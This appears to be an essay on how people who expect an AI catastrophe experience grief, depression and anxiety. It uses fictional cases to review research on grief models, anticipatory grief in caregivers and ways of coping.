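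Ruth has an eight-year-old son. Last year she stopped paying into his university fund. She longs to know him at thirty. She cries when she marks his height on the kitchen door frame, or when other parents discuss secondary schools, but it passes after a while. She laughs at his jokes and is looking forward to their camping trip. She regrets the evenings she spent at the office, though she thinks she is a good mother on the whole.

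Colin has felt low for a month, starting each day when he wakes at four in the morning. He used to love cycling and has stopped. Seeing friends makes no difference, and he felt nothing when his paper won a prize. He thinks he is a fraud and that his team would be better off without him. He blames all this on AI, but he feels just as bad on days when he hardly thinks about it.

Farida checks the AI news about forty times a day and gets up at night to see whether a company has released a new model. A reassuring post calms her for ten minutes. She is tense and snaps at her husband. But she still pays into her pension and hopes to have a second child. She is mostly afraid of missing the one piece of news that would make it clear what she should do.

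Ruth is probably grieving. Her sadness comes in waves, she can enjoy herself, and she has given up part of the future she had planned. Colin has five of the nine symptoms of depression: low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, poor concentration and a sense of worthlessness. He has had them for more than two weeks, and he probably meets the criteria for depression if they are disrupting his work or causing serious distress. He may also be grieving, but that wouldn't rule out depression.

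Farida is worrying about a catastrophe that she thinks may or may not happen. If her worries have been hard to control for six months and now extend to money, her health and her daughter's school, she may have generalised anxiety disorder. If they are only about AI, a clinician might consider adjustment disorder or another anxiety disorder, or might decide that she has a bad habit but no disorder.

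A therapist who asked only about their forecasts, sleep and concentration couldn't tell the three apart. She would learn more by asking what sets the feelings off, what they still enjoy and what they think of themselves. She would also need to ask again later, because Ruth could stop enjoying her son's company and become depressed, or Farida could decide against the second child and begin to grieve.

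### When to get professional help

Suicidal thoughts need professional help whatever the diagnosis. They are a symptom of depression, but they also occur in demoralisation and severe grief, and Barnhill reports that people with adjustment disorder also have a higher risk of suicide. Anyone who has a plan, or is afraid of acting on such thoughts, should contact emergency services or a crisis line immediately. The crisis line in the United States is 988, and Samaritans can be reached in the UK and Ireland on 116 123.

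Colin hasn't mentioned suicide, but his belief that his team would be better off without him is a warning sign, and someone should ask him directly about suicide. Thinking about human extinction is different from wanting to be dead. Ruth, for example, often thinks about death because she wants her son to live.

Other signs are also good reasons to see a doctor or therapist, especially if they last for more than a couple of weeks:

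- no longer enjoying anything
- feeling worthless
- being unable to work, eat properly or look after one's children
- worrying so much that it is impossible to rest

Ruth might also want to see a therapist. Even without a disorder, she could benefit from talking to someone who won't argue about her forecast.

### Can someone be right about AI and still be ill?

Colin may refuse help, arguing that despair is the sane response to a 60% chance that everyone will die and that the people who feel fine are the ones with a problem. Some descriptions of mental disorders seem to support him. Another overview, *Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, calls the worry in that condition "unrealistic", and one way to qualify for adjustment disorder is distress out of proportion to its cause.

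The criteria for depression don't depend on whether a person has good reason to be sad, so someone whose sadness is justified can still be depressed. Under the note on significant losses, clinicians should check for depression even when intense sadness may be understandable.

Dying patients are the best comparison, because they are right about what is going to happen to them. Periyakoil and Hallenbeck still argue that depression is not a normal part of dying. They cite estimates that 22 to 75% of dying patients are depressed. The range is too wide to infer much about the true rate, but even if it is 75%, a quarter of patients know they are dying and aren't depressed.

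In one case, an 82-year-old man with advanced prostate cancer was eating little and having spells of crying. One daughter thought he was coming to terms with his death, the other thought he was depressed, and his doctor wasn't sure. After he had counselling and began taking an antidepressant, his mood and energy improved, although he was still right that he was dying. He died a few weeks later. One case can't show which treatment helped, or whether he would have improved anyway.

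The objection is stronger for anxiety, because clinicians have to judge whether a worry is excessive, and they may know much less about AI than the patient. They can still ask what the worrying achieves. Even if Farida's 60% estimate is correct, she learns hardly anything from checking the news forty times a day that she wouldn't learn from checking it once.

A therapist can thus treat Colin without arguing about P(doom). But depression makes people pessimistic, so Colin's estimate may be partly a result of his mood. If it rose from 20% to 60% in the month he stopped cycling, he has good reason to work it out again when he is better.

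## What models of grieving predict about coping

Ruth, who is probably grieving for her son's adulthood, may want to know whether the feeling will pass, and whether it would help to think about it more, or less. Psychologists have several models of how people adapt to a loss, and their predictions differ on these questions. Most describe people after a death, so they need some adjusting before they apply to a loss that is uncertain and still to come.

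### Stages

Kübler-Ross thought dying people take in an unbearable fact gradually, moving through her five stages from denial to acceptance. Her 1969 book, *On Death and Dying*, had a chapter about patients' families, but she didn't turn to bereavement itself until 2005, according to *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet*, a critical review of how websites present the model. By then she thought people had badly misunderstood the stages. They "were never meant to tuck messy emotions into neat packages", she wrote in a passage that *Gynecological cancers* quotes.

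The five-stage model of grief predicts that someone who comes to expect an AI catastrophe will first dismiss the forecasts, then be angry with the AI companies, and then look for a way to escape the catastrophe. The model then predicts a period of misery, which would be a sign of progress, before she reaches some kind of peace.

*An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief* (Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known test of that theory. Interviewers asked 233 bereaved people in Connecticut about disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance, between 1 and 24 months after the death. The study used disbelief in place of denial and yearning in place of bargaining.

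The raw answers did not fit the model. Acceptance, rather than disbelief, was the most common of the five responses throughout, even in the early months, and yearning was the strongest of the painful feelings. The researchers then put the five measures on a common scale to compare when each rose and fell. On that scale, disbelief was highest at one month, yearning at four, anger at five and depression at six, while acceptance kept rising. The model predicts this order, and the researchers concluded that they had identified the normal stages of grief.

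Rescaling shows when a feeling peaked but hides how strong it was, so a slight rise in anger looks the same as a large rise in yearning. Averages could also peak in the right order without anyone having gone through the stages, for example if one widow yearned most in the fourth month, another was angriest in the fifth and a third was most depressed in the sixth. The sample was also narrow. In Open to Hope's *Dear Dr. Prigerson*, a psychotherapist who had lost a child objected to a newspaper article that applied the results to bereaved parents, because 83% of the sample had lost a spouse and the average age was 62. This matters here because the people in AI safety who write about grief are often young parents afraid for their children.

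In *An examination of stage theory of grief* (2010), Holland and Neimeyer repeated the test with an ethnically diverse group of young adults and included violent as well as natural deaths. They found limited support for the stages, and some evidence that people felt worse and less accepting as the second anniversary of the death approached. That second finding is hard to reconcile with a process that ends in acceptance. FORRT's *An Empirical Examination of the Stage Theory of Grief*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

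Some evidence for the stages is weaker still. *Anticipatory grief and experience of providing at-home palliative care among informal caregivers* found that some Croatian spouses were in denial, some were depressed and some were slowly accepting the coming death, and considered this consistent with Kübler-Ross's five stages. But different people can be in different states without any of them moving through all five, so "states" is probably a better word than "stages". *Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People's Needs*, an Italian survey, lists the idea of predictable stages first among nine myths about grief.

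Commentators still use the stages to describe reactions to AI. Bratton, in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, classes people who call AI mere statistics as in denial, those who hope to control it through ethics and regulation as bargaining, and those who foresee extinction as depressed. In his account, people are grieving the belief that intelligence is unique to humans, a loss that involves no deaths. He also says that his stages come in no particular order and are "mere typology", which removes the theory's main prediction. An alignment researcher with a P(doom) of 90% would count as both bargaining and depressed, but neither label predicts how she will feel next year.

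Reingold (2026), in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, applies the stages of grief to mathematicians, whose open problems AI has begun to solve. He thinks they have moved past denial into some mixture of anger, bargaining and depression. He tells senior colleagues, himself included, to "snap out of it", because younger mathematicians need their leadership. This may be good advice, but it assumes that people can choose to skip stages, which they couldn't do if grief really went through natural stages.

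Reingold's examples of bargaining include the hope that AI companies will pause or stop proving theorems, though he agrees that pushing back on the companies is important. Kübler-Ross's patients were bargaining for something nobody could give them, but a company can stop training a model. The demand for a pause is a policy proposal, so it is more useful to ask whether a pause would work than to treat the demand as a symptom by calling it "bargaining".

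"Acceptance" is equally ambiguous in discussions of AI. It could mean believing the forecast, being at peace with it, or giving up on preventing it. A dying patient may reach all three at about the same time, but a researcher can believe a grim forecast for years while working hard to keep it from coming true.

### Grief work and tasks

Freud and Lindemann thought that mourners recover by doing grief work. The American psychologist J. William Worden later divided this work into four tasks: accepting that the loss is real, working through the pain, adjusting to a world without the dead person, and finding a lasting connection with them while getting on with life. Unlike stages, tasks require mourners to act, and mourners can leave them undone.

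Three of Worden's tasks fit Ruth badly. She can't accept a loss as real when she thinks it has a 60% chance of happening, and she can't adjust to her son's absence while he is in the next room. If nobody survives, no one will be left to keep up a connection with the dead. Only the second task, working through the pain, still applies. On this view, Ruth is right to let herself cry beside the door frame where she marks her son's height, and a colleague who never cries will suffer for it later.

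*The Myths of Coping With Loss* (Wortman and Silver, 1989) challenged that prediction. Wortman and Silver compared five common assumptions with the best studies they could find of bereavement and spinal cord injury. The assumptions were that everyone becomes distressed or depressed after a major loss, that anyone who doesn't has something wrong with them, that people must work through the loss, that they recover fairly soon, and that they eventually come to terms with it.

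Most bereaved people in these studies did not become depressed, and delayed grief seems to be rare. In one study, 35% of 109 widows and widowers were definitely or probably depressed a month after the death. Of the 71 who weren't, only three had become depressed by the fourth month, and one person became depressed for the first time at thirteen months. In another study, 32 of 99 widows had little distress after a month, and 94% of them still had little two years later.

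Wortman and Silver's own study followed 124 parents whose babies had died of sudden infant death syndrome. Three weeks after the death, some parents were searching for a reason, thinking of ways they could have prevented it, and unable to stop thinking about the loss. The more they did this, the more distressed they were eighteen months later. Other parents had little distress from the start, and most of them stayed that way. The study found no sign that these parents were calm because they had loved their children less. They were no more likely than the others to say that the pregnancy had been unplanned, and they remembered their babies as just as beautiful, intelligent and happy.

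The father who lectures on global catastrophes thinks about the danger every day and isn't much bothered by it. Going by the evidence on bereaved parents, he will probably stay well, though a strict believer in grief work would suspect him of denial. That evidence doesn't fully cover his case, because the parents' loss had already happened, while he may yet see the danger get much closer.

The finding about parents who searched for reasons applies less well to AI safety researchers, because the parents' search could no longer save the baby. Thinking of ways to prevent deaths is a safety researcher's job and may do some good, so it needn't be a bad sign.

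The evidence also has problems. A parent who can't stop thinking about her baby three weeks after the death may simply be grieving more intensely than other parents, which would also explain why she might still be doing so after eighteen months. Wortman and Silver grant that some of the people who were most depressed after a loss may have had psychological problems before it. They also found one exception to their claim about delayed grief. Widows from marriages full of conflict showed little distress in the first weeks but had more difficulty than other widows a year and more after the death. Critics replied that Wortman and Silver had created myths of their own, partly by attributing assumptions to researchers who didn't generally hold them. The evidence still supports the modest conclusion that many people do well without visibly working through a loss, so nobody should push Ruth's calm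 colleague to grieve.

Not everyone recovers quickly. Lindemann thought that a psychiatrist could usually settle an uncomplicated case of grief in four to six weeks, but in one of the studies of widows, 26% were still highly distressed after two years.

Outsiders often make both mistakes at once. Wortman and Silver describe people who insist that anyone who has suffered a loss must be in pain (a "requirement of mourning") but frown on open displays of it (a "requirement of cheerfulness"). The mother in the effective altruism movement described much the same conflicting demands among people who expect an AI catastrophe.

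### The dual process model

In 1999 the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut proposed that grieving people have two kinds of problem and can't attend to both at once. Loss-oriented coping deals with the loss itself, and includes yearning for the dead person, going over the death and looking at old photographs. Restoration-oriented coping deals with the changes the loss has brought. A widow, for example, may have to learn to do the accounts, find new company and decide whether to sell the house. People who cope well move back and forth between the two, and also take time off from both. This "oscillation", as Stroebe and Schut called it, lets people face the pain in amounts they can bear, so avoiding the loss for a while is part of coping with it.

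Here is how a week might go for Ruth.

| Day | What Ruth does | Kind of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Cries in the car after other parents discuss secondary schools | Loss |
| Tuesday | Decides what to do with the money she had saved for her son's university fees | Restoration |
| Wednesday | Plays badminton and forgets about AI for two hours | Time off |
| Thursday | Reads a new forecast and keeps picturing her son at thirty | Loss |
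| Friday | Finishes testing an AI model for dangerous abilities | Hard to say |
| Saturday | Buys a tent with her son for their camping trip | Restoration or time off |
| Sunday | Looks through his baby photographs, then helps him with his homework | Loss, then restoration |

Working on AI is hard to classify for someone who expects a catastrophe, because the job reminds her of what she expects to lose and also gives her something practical to do about it. A colleague who sees her work fifty hours a week can't tell from the hours whether she is stuck in her loss, and would have to ask what she thinks about while she works.

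Restoration also involves less before a catastrophe than after a death. A widow is building a life she will go on living. If Ruth expects everyone to die, she has no life afterwards to prepare for, so restoration involves only revising her plans and looking after the life she has now. If she expects people to survive under AI control, she has more to prepare for, but she can hardly know what.

The model predicts that Ruth will cope better than a colleague who thinks about extinction all day, and better than one who can't bear to hear it mentioned. AI safety writers disagree about whether to face the prospect or avoid thinking about it, and Stroebe and Schut would suggest alternating between the two. *'I'm tired of justifying why my life has stopped'*, a study of young people who had cared for a dying relative, notes that researchers have seldom applied the model before a death, although it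 seems relevant there.

Bereaved people generally recognise both kinds of coping in themselves, and they tend to shift from loss towards restoration over time. Researchers have found it much harder to show that moving between the two, called oscillation, helps. *Meaning and coping orientation of bereaved parents* calls oscillation "notoriously difficult to measure". The study uses a questionnaire with three statements about loss, such as "I dwell on my sorrow", and four about restoration, such as "I try to look ahead".

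*Are Mediators of Grief Reactions Better Predictors Than Risk Factors?* measures a related kind of movement, between confronting problems and avoiding them, by subtracting the average score for one from the average score for the other. But this measures the balance between the two rather than movement between them. Someone who does a little of both all day gets the same score as someone who intensely confronts problems all morning and completely avoids them all afternoon.

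A better method is to ask people how they feel several times a day. Until recently, hardly anyone had done this for grief. Lenferink, Terbrack and colleagues (2024), in *Fluctuations of prolonged grief disorder reactions*, write that theory supported the idea of "waves of grief" but no data yet did. They found that at least some grief reactions rise and fall in daily life. The severity of people's grief correlated with the size of the changes from one report to the next, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.68.

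This doesn't necessarily contradict the dual process model, which treats movement between grief and practical life as healthy. Lenferink and colleagues measured how much people's pain varied, and pain can vary a lot in someone who never turns to the practical side of life. Mild grief also has less room to vary. The link remained, though slightly weaker, when the researchers allowed for scores too close to the bottom of the scale.

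In *An experience sampling study exploring associations between contextual factors and prolonged grief* (2025), Pociūnaitė, Kraiss and colleagues asked 53 bereaved adults to rate 11 grief reactions five times a day for two weeks. Later in the day, people felt lonelier and found it harder to move on. Pociūnaitė and colleagues conclude that grief may depend on context. Some of what looks like a way of coping may therefore reflect the time of day, and it might be better for Ruth not to judge her future late at night.

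Trials of therapy based on the model are also inconclusive. In one, widowed people attended seven group sessions about loss and seven about restoration, while a comparison group had sessions about loss only. Both groups improved, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant, possibly because the programme ignored what each person most urgently needed. Chow, Caserta and colleagues (2018), in *A Cluster Randomized Controlled Trial of Bereavement Group Intervention*, describe the benefits of bereavement programmes in general as modest, and say that most widowed older people manage without one.

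Nine bereaved people in Copenhagen also criticised the model, in nine meetings with researchers. They recognised the movement between loss and restoration, but said that the two had overlapped almost completely at first. One man went back to work and still felt his heart being squeezed. They didn't think they had ever had time off from grief. Ruth, by contrast, does forget about AI when she plays badminton, but forgetting is much easier for her because her son is alive and well.

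In *Overload* (2016), Stroebe and Schut added a possibility that their model had neglected, that bereaved people may simply have too much to deal with. They argued that this helps explain bereaved people's wider mental and physical health problems. Moving between two kinds of problem is little use to someone who can't manage either. An AI safety researcher may be in that position if she has a new model to test by Friday, a fellowship that ends in March and a child she is frightened for. Stroebe and Schut's model predicts that a lighter workload would help her more than better ways of grieving.

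### Meaning and double awareness

The American psychologist Robert Neimeyer thinks that people live by a story about who they are and where their lives are going. A loss can fit that story, as when a woman's father dies at ninety. She may miss him badly, but she always expected to outlive him. When a loss breaks the story, as the death of a young child does, mourners have to find meaning in what happened or work out a new story. Neimeyer calls this meaning reconstruction, and thinks grief is harder for those who can't manage it.

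On this view, P(doom) alone is a poor guide to how much someone will suffer. The father who doubts that his daughter will reach adolescence has lost his story twice, first with his religious faith and then with his hope that science would defeat ageing. The model predicts that he will find it harder to adapt than someone with the same forecast who never expected much of the future. It also predicts that work on AI safety can help people cope if it gives them a part to play, and that they will struggle if they stop believing in the work.

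The evidence that people need to find meaning is mixed. In the study of parents whose babies had died, the vast majority could find no meaning in the death at three weeks, three months or eighteen months. This partly fits the model, since few losses are harder to make sense of. But the number of parents who found no meaning rose between the first and second interviews, so time alone didn't help them find it. Warning seems to matter. According to Wortman and Silver, 61% of people who had lost a spouse suddenly were still asking why two to four years later, compared with 29% of those who had been forewarned. People who expect an AI catastrophe have plenty of warning, but unlike the forewarned widows, who knew what their husbands were dying of, they may not know how it would happen.

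It is also unclear whether a broken story causes distress or results from it. Thomsen, Bluck and colleagues (2024), in *I Changed After the Death*, found that over 16 months, people with more symptoms of mental illness went on to tell stories about their loss with less sense of control and less closeness to others. Distress can evidently make the story bleaker, much as Colin's depression may have raised his P(doom).

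Clinicians use the term "double awareness" for the capacity of patients with advanced cancer to face death while staying engaged in life. A woman with incurable cancer might write letters for her daughters to open after she dies, and in the same hour care whether her tomatoes will ripen. She can enjoy the garden while still aware of the cancer, whereas in the dual process model people mostly alternate between facing the loss and attending to the rest of life.

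A therapy called CALM is meant to help such patients with both. It usually takes three to six sessions of up to an hour each and covers four subjects: symptoms and dealing with doctors, changes in oneself and one's relationships, meaning and purpose, and the future and death. Rodin, Lo and colleagues (2018), in *Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM)*, tested it on 305 patients in Toronto who could expect to live about 12 to 18 more months. They randomly assigned 151 to CALM plus usual care and 154 to usual care alone.

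After three months, the CALM group scored 1.09 points lower on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. The effect size was 0.23, so the groups differed by about a quarter of the normal spread between patients. After six months, the difference was 1.29 points and the effect size was 0.29. Both effects are small. Patients who had CALM also felt better prepared for the end of life at six months.

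The averages include many patients who weren't depressed at the start. Among those who were, 52% of the CALM group and 33% of the others had improved by a clinically important amount after three months, according to The ASCO Post (2017). *Brief Intervention Helps Advanced Cancer Patients Cope*, in the Journal of Oncology Navigation & Survivorship, reports that 13% of the CALM group and 30% of the others had symptoms of depression at three months among patients who weren't depressed at the start. These differences look more impressive than the averages, but they are more likely to be due to chance because Rodin and colleagues added the analyses after the trial.

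In a planned analysis, CALM reduced distress about death in patients who had started with a moderate amount of it, with effect sizes of 0.46 at three months and 0.68 at six. It had no effect on those who had started with the least distress or the most. Perhaps the least distressed had little to gain, and the most distressed couldn't yet bear to discuss death.

The patients knew which treatment they were getting, and those on usual care got less attention from a therapist. About a quarter had died or dropped out by six months. Only 54% of the CALM group had completed three sessions by the main assessment, which may have made the therapy look weaker than it is. Above all, the researchers didn't measure double awareness, so CALM may have worked for some other reason, such as giving patients a kind person to talk to.

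Other therapies help dying patients too. *Psychotherapeutic Approach for Advanced Illness* cites a meta-analysis of 32 trials in palliative care, in which cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness reduced depression more than dignity therapy did. Dignity therapy helps people leave a legacy, so Neimeyer's model might have predicted that it would do better.

A version of CALM for people in AI safety could keep the sessions on relationships, meaning and the future, and drop the ones on symptoms and doctors. But the cancer patients' forecasts were reliable, since two thirds of the patients had died within a year of the trial's end. A parent who expects extinction, unlike the patients, can't leave letters for anyone to open afterwards, and has to find meaning in something that doesn't need to last. One couple seem to have done this by hoping to give their daughter a good childhood, however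 long it lasted.

### Where the models disagree

Nobody has tested these models on people who expect an AI catastrophe. Follow-up studies of caregivers test some of the same ideas for grief before a death, but they can't show what happens when the forecast keeps changing. A similar study of people in AI safety would have to record each person's P(doom) at every follow-up, because someone whose estimate falls from 60% to 20% may feel better for that reason alone, and on a questionnaire this could look like acceptance.

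The table lists the main disagreements and what researchers could look for to settle them.

| Question | Competing predictions | Deciding observation |
|---|---|---|
| Do feelings follow a fixed order once someone expects a catastrophe? | Stages: yes, ending in acceptance. The other models: no | Ask the same people about all five feelings every month for two years, and check each person's order instead of the average |
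| What happens to someone who stays calm and rarely thinks about it? | Grief work: distress comes later. Wortman and Silver: it usually doesn't. Dual process: trouble is likely if she never faces the loss at all | Follow calm people for several years, including periods of alarming news |
| What happens to someone who dwells on it every day? | Grief work: she gradually feels better. Dual process: she gets stuck | Compare people who start out equally distressed but spend different amounts of time on it, and see who is better a year later |
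| What does it mean if grief returns after months of calm? | Stages: she hadn't really accepted it. Dual process: this is normal | See whether people whose grief returns do any worse in the long run than people whose grief doesn't |
| Who suffers most at the same P(doom)? | Meaning: people whose life story depended on a long future. The other models: no clear prediction | Record what people had hoped for before they became worried about AI, then compare people with equal estimates |
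| Can someone face the catastrophe and enjoy life at the same moment? | Dual process: mostly by turns. Double awareness: yes | Ask about both several times a day, and see whether they occur together in people who are coping well |

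## How grief before a loss affects functioning

Caregivers who grieve most before a death generally do worse after it, although Lindemann hoped that grieving early would leave people with less grief afterwards. Ruth's tears beside the door frame may therefore not spare her any grief later. She also thinks she may die at the same time as her son. If she does, the only effects of grief that matter are those on her sleep, work and family before then, and researchers know much less about these.

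### Does grieving early help later?

In *Do we need to change our understanding of anticipatory grief in caregivers?*, Nielsen and colleagues reviewed how researchers had defined and measured anticipatory grief and preparedness, and whether either was related to how caregivers fared. They included only studies published from 1990 to 2015 that had used a measurement tool with adults caring for a terminally ill adult. The review covered 34 articles, according to *Resolving Anticipatory Grief and Enhancing Dignity at the End of Life*, by Patinadan, Tan-Ho and colleagues. It didn't confirm Lindemann's hope. Caregivers with high grief and low preparedness tended to do worse after the death, and some developed complicated grief, an older name for roughly what clinicians now call prolonged grief disorder.

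The same group then studied the question on a much larger scale. In 2012 they began writing to Danish patients who had registered for help with the cost of medicines because they were terminally ill, asking each patient's closest caregiver to fill in a questionnaire. *Facing bereavement* (Nielsen, 2016) reports that 3,635 caregivers took part, 38% of those invited. Within six months 2,420 of them had lost the patient, and 2,125 of these filled in a second questionnaire six months after the death. Their average age was 62 and 70% were women, according to BMJ's *Shortcuts* (2017), a digest of medical research.

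Severe grief was more common among these caregivers while the patient was alive than after the death. Before the death, 15.1% had severe grief symptoms. Six months after it, 7.6% had complicated grief, or 8.4% without the requirement that symptoms last more than six months. *Family caregiver grief and post-loss adjustment*, a smaller study, found the same pattern, though only 87 of its 156 caregivers answered after the death.

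The people who struggled afterwards were often those who had struggled before.

| Caregiver's state before the death | Complicated grief six months after | Moderate to severe depression six months after |
|---|---|---|
| All caregivers | 7.6% | 12.1% |
| Severe grief | 26% | 33% |
| Moderate to severe depression | 28% | 47% |
| Mild depression or none | 4% | 6% |

After the researchers adjusted for burden, preparedness, education and other factors, severe grief before the death was still associated with 3.9 times the odds of complicated grief (plausible range 2.4 to 6.1) and 1.8 times the odds of depression (1.2 to 2.8). Early depression predicted both outcomes more strongly, with odds ratios of 5.6 and 11.3.

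Lindemann expected the opposite. Even so, about three quarters of the severely grieving caregivers did not have complicated grief six months after the death.

### Could something else explain the link?

A man who has been prone to low moods since his teens will probably score high on a grief questionnaire while his wife is dying and again a year later, even if the early grief did nothing to cause the later grief. A very close marriage or an especially distressing illness could also raise both scores. In *Longitudinal Trajectories of Grief Before and After Bereavement*, relatives of patients with respiratory disease were more likely to have high or prolonged grief, though this was a small study at a single centre.

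Existing depression can't fully explain the link in the Danish figures. Among the 1,708 caregivers who had mild depression or none before the death, severe grief at that time was still associated with 5.4 times the odds of complicated grief afterward. A lifelong tendency to distress might still explain the link, because someone can have that tendency without being depressed in the week of the questionnaire.

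A longer follow-up of the Danish caregivers makes this more plausible. *Grief trajectories and long-term health effects in bereaved relatives* (2025) sorted 1,735 of them into five groups by their grief before the death and six months and three years after it. Two groups began with high grief, which fell after the death in 310 people and stayed high in 107.

From three to ten years after the death, those 107 people had 5.6 times the odds of taking antidepressants as people whose grief had always been low, and they were more likely to die. But six months before the death, they were already seeing their doctors more often and getting more antidepressants and sedatives. The researchers acknowledge that these earlier problems may explain some of the later ones.

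Sorting this out requires knowing what people were like before anyone was dying. *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief* (Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues, 2002) draws on interviews with 1,532 married people in the Detroit area in 1987 and 1988. Over the following years, 319 of them lost their spouse, and 205 of these gave interviews both 6 and 18 months after the death. The first interview took place, on average, about two and a half years before the death. Most of the 205 fitted one of five patterns.

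| Pattern | Depression before the death | Depression after the death | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Low | Low throughout | 45.9% |
| Chronic grief | Low | Raised at 6 and 18 months | 15.6% |
| Common grief | Low | Raised at 6 months, back to its old level by 18 | 10.7% |
| Improvement | High | Lower at 6 and 18 months | 10.2% |
| Chronic depression | High | Still high at 6 and 18 months | 7.8% |

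Of the 48 people in the two groups with lasting distress, 16 had been depressed long before they were widowed. A study that began only after their spouses died could easily have counted all 48 as chronic grievers.

The first interviews also gave clues about who would do well. Resilient people had been more accepting of death, agreeing, for example, that it is simply part of life. They had been as happy in their marriages as the chronic grievers, and the interviewers had found them just as warm. Chronic grievers had depended more on their spouses, and many had been terrified of losing them. Of the chronic grievers, 44% had lost a spouse who had been healthy, compared with 21% of the whole group.

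This suggests that warning of a death may help people even if early grief doesn't. A woman whose husband is ill for a year can learn to manage the money and get used to sleeping alone, whether or not she grieves during that time.

Bonanno and colleagues couldn't test Lindemann's hope directly because they measured depression, not grief, at the first interview, when many of the spouses may have been well. Their participants were also 72 on average, and the researchers expected chronic grief to be more common in younger people. The study is most useful here as a warning about method. If a survey found that grieving AI safety researchers were often depressed, it wouldn't show which of them had been depressed before they heard of AI risk.

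### Grief or preparedness?

Researchers have measured preparedness separately because of the idea that time to prepare is what helps. They distinguish being ready to look after a patient from being ready for the patient's death. Readiness for the death has practical and emotional sides, and people can have one without the other. In *Practical and emotional preparation for death*, 57% of 143 people caring for someone with dementia felt very prepared in practical ways, but 29% felt very prepared emotionally.

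People who feel ready for a death are generally less distressed. *End-of-life preparedness and emotional suffering in patients and caregivers*, an international study, found less emotional suffering among patients in their last months who felt fully prepared, and among caregivers who did, both before and after the death. In *Exploring the Role of Practical and Emotional Death Preparation*, a survey of 171 Korean caregivers, those who were better prepared practically were less anxious and depressed. But preparation may not be the cause, since people who are less distressed may find it easier to visit a lawyer and talk about a funeral.

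When researchers consider grief and preparedness together, grief usually has the stronger link with distress. In *The Relationship Between Pre-Loss Grief, Preparedness and Psychological Health Outcomes*, preparedness for the death had no significant link with depression, anxiety or satisfaction with life once the model included grief, which was linked to all three. But people who felt prepared had fewer bodily complaints. In the Danish study, low preparedness was associated with 1.7 times the odds of later depression, but it wasn't among the reported predictors of complicated grief. Nielsen measured preparedness with a single question, which may have hidden a stronger effect.

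Being ready to look after the patient seems to matter less. In *Intensity of Predeath Grief and Postdeath Grief of Family Caregivers*, caregivers who felt well prepared for nursing grieved about as much as the others, before and after the death. *'Regrets become a lasting source of pain'*, a 2025 interview study, notes that existing evidence doesn't identify which parts of preparing for a death help.

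Most practical preparation, such as writing a will, is pointless if humanity goes extinct. The finding about patients is more encouraging for Ruth, because patients also have no life after the expected death to prepare for, yet those who felt ready suffered less.

Uncertainty about whether an AI catastrophe will happen may make it hard to feel ready for one. According to *Experiences of death preparedness among family caregivers of terminal patients*, which combined the results of interview studies, caregivers find it harder to prepare when they waver between hoping for recovery and facing the death. Someone with a P(doom) of 50% could waver for twenty years, much longer than the few months a cancer patient's husband might.

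### Life while waiting

Caregivers often struggle before the death. In the full Danish sample, 32.4% had severe grief, significant depression or a heavy burden of care, and many had more than one. On a standard health questionnaire, where the average person scores about 50, they averaged 50 for physical health but 41 for mental health.

They also seem to have had trouble concentrating. The researchers adapted their grief questionnaire from one for bereaved people, replacing a question about moving on with one about difficulty concentrating. Without the concentration question, 73 of the 311 people with severe grief no longer met the threshold. Dropping any question would lower the count somewhat, but in the questionnaire used after the death, leaving out the question about moving on removed only 13 of 167 people.

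*Psychosocial factors affecting the bereavement experience of relatives of palliative-stage cancer patients* (Hasdenteufel and Quintard, 2022) lists other effects of grief that could interfere with ordinary life, including insomnia, loss of energy, intrusive images, disorganised thinking, heavier drinking and difficulty keeping up with other people. However, the list mainly describes people after a death, and the 18 studies reviewed scored only 10 out of 32 on average for quality.

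Caregivers may also function badly for reasons unrelated to grief. *Intensity of Predeath Grief and Postdeath Grief of Family Caregivers* used the shortened Anticipatory Grief Scale, whose behavioural part includes sleeping badly. Caregivers with a heavy burden averaged 23.1 on that part, and those with a light burden averaged 16.6. After the death, when the nursing was over, the two groups' grief no longer differed significantly. A man may sleep badly because he is grieving or because he has to turn his wife in bed during the night, and either would raise his grief score.

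Ruth's son sleeps through the night, so studies of caregivers probably overstate how tired grief alone would make her. Her job may tire her instead, and measuring the effect of her grief would require separating it from the effect of her working hours.

Distress can affect how well people look after others. *Witnessing the end, supporting the living*, a Turkish study, describes caregivers' psychological well-being as key to whether they can keep caring compassionately. Parents who expect a catastrophe might likewise become less patient with their children, or too preoccupied to enjoy them. They might also become more attentive, as some people do when they think time is short. These studies don't show which is more common.

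There is even less evidence about paid work. Caregivers lose jobs and promotions, but often because caregiving takes so much time, so we can infer little from this about whether a grieving engineer makes more mistakes. About half of Greenberg's respondents said that psychological problems hurt their effectiveness, but his survey had no question about grief.

Nielsen found that severe grief was more common among caregivers who felt they had received too much information about the patient's prognosis. The information may have upset them, or people who are already upset may find any information too much. Either explanation would be a reason for someone in Ruth's position not to decide about a second child or a new job on the evening she reads an alarming forecast. It is an open question whether grieving people make worse decisions of this kind.

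### Which ways of coping go with less grief?

*A systematic review of coping and pre-death grief among dementia family caregivers* (Wangliu and Che, 2025) is the most useful summary of how people cope while they wait for a loss. It covers 12 studies, most of them from Western countries. Five were about what caregivers did to cope, and seven were about what they could draw on, such as confidence or good friends.

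Caregivers tended to grieve less if they accepted the situation, kept their sense of humour, learned about the illness, dealt with practical problems or asked for help. Those who relied on denial, avoidance or blaming themselves tended to grieve more. Caregivers also grieved less if they felt able to handle caregiving, found life understandable and manageable, had religious faith or were satisfied with their relationships. The number of people they knew made no difference.

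These links could easily run the other way, since it is easier to joke about an illness on a good day. Wangliu and Che say that few studies have followed caregivers over time. In one study they include, caregivers with a heavier burden did less to tackle problems or seek support, and those who did less grieved more. People may cope badly because they are exhausted. If so, advice on coping won't help them much.

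"Avoidance" also covers very different behaviours. The Brief COPE, a common coping questionnaire, includes items on both self-distraction and denial. A total avoidance score therefore doesn't distinguish Ruth's two hours of badminton from a colleague's refusal ever to discuss AI, although the dual process model predicts that only the badminton will help.

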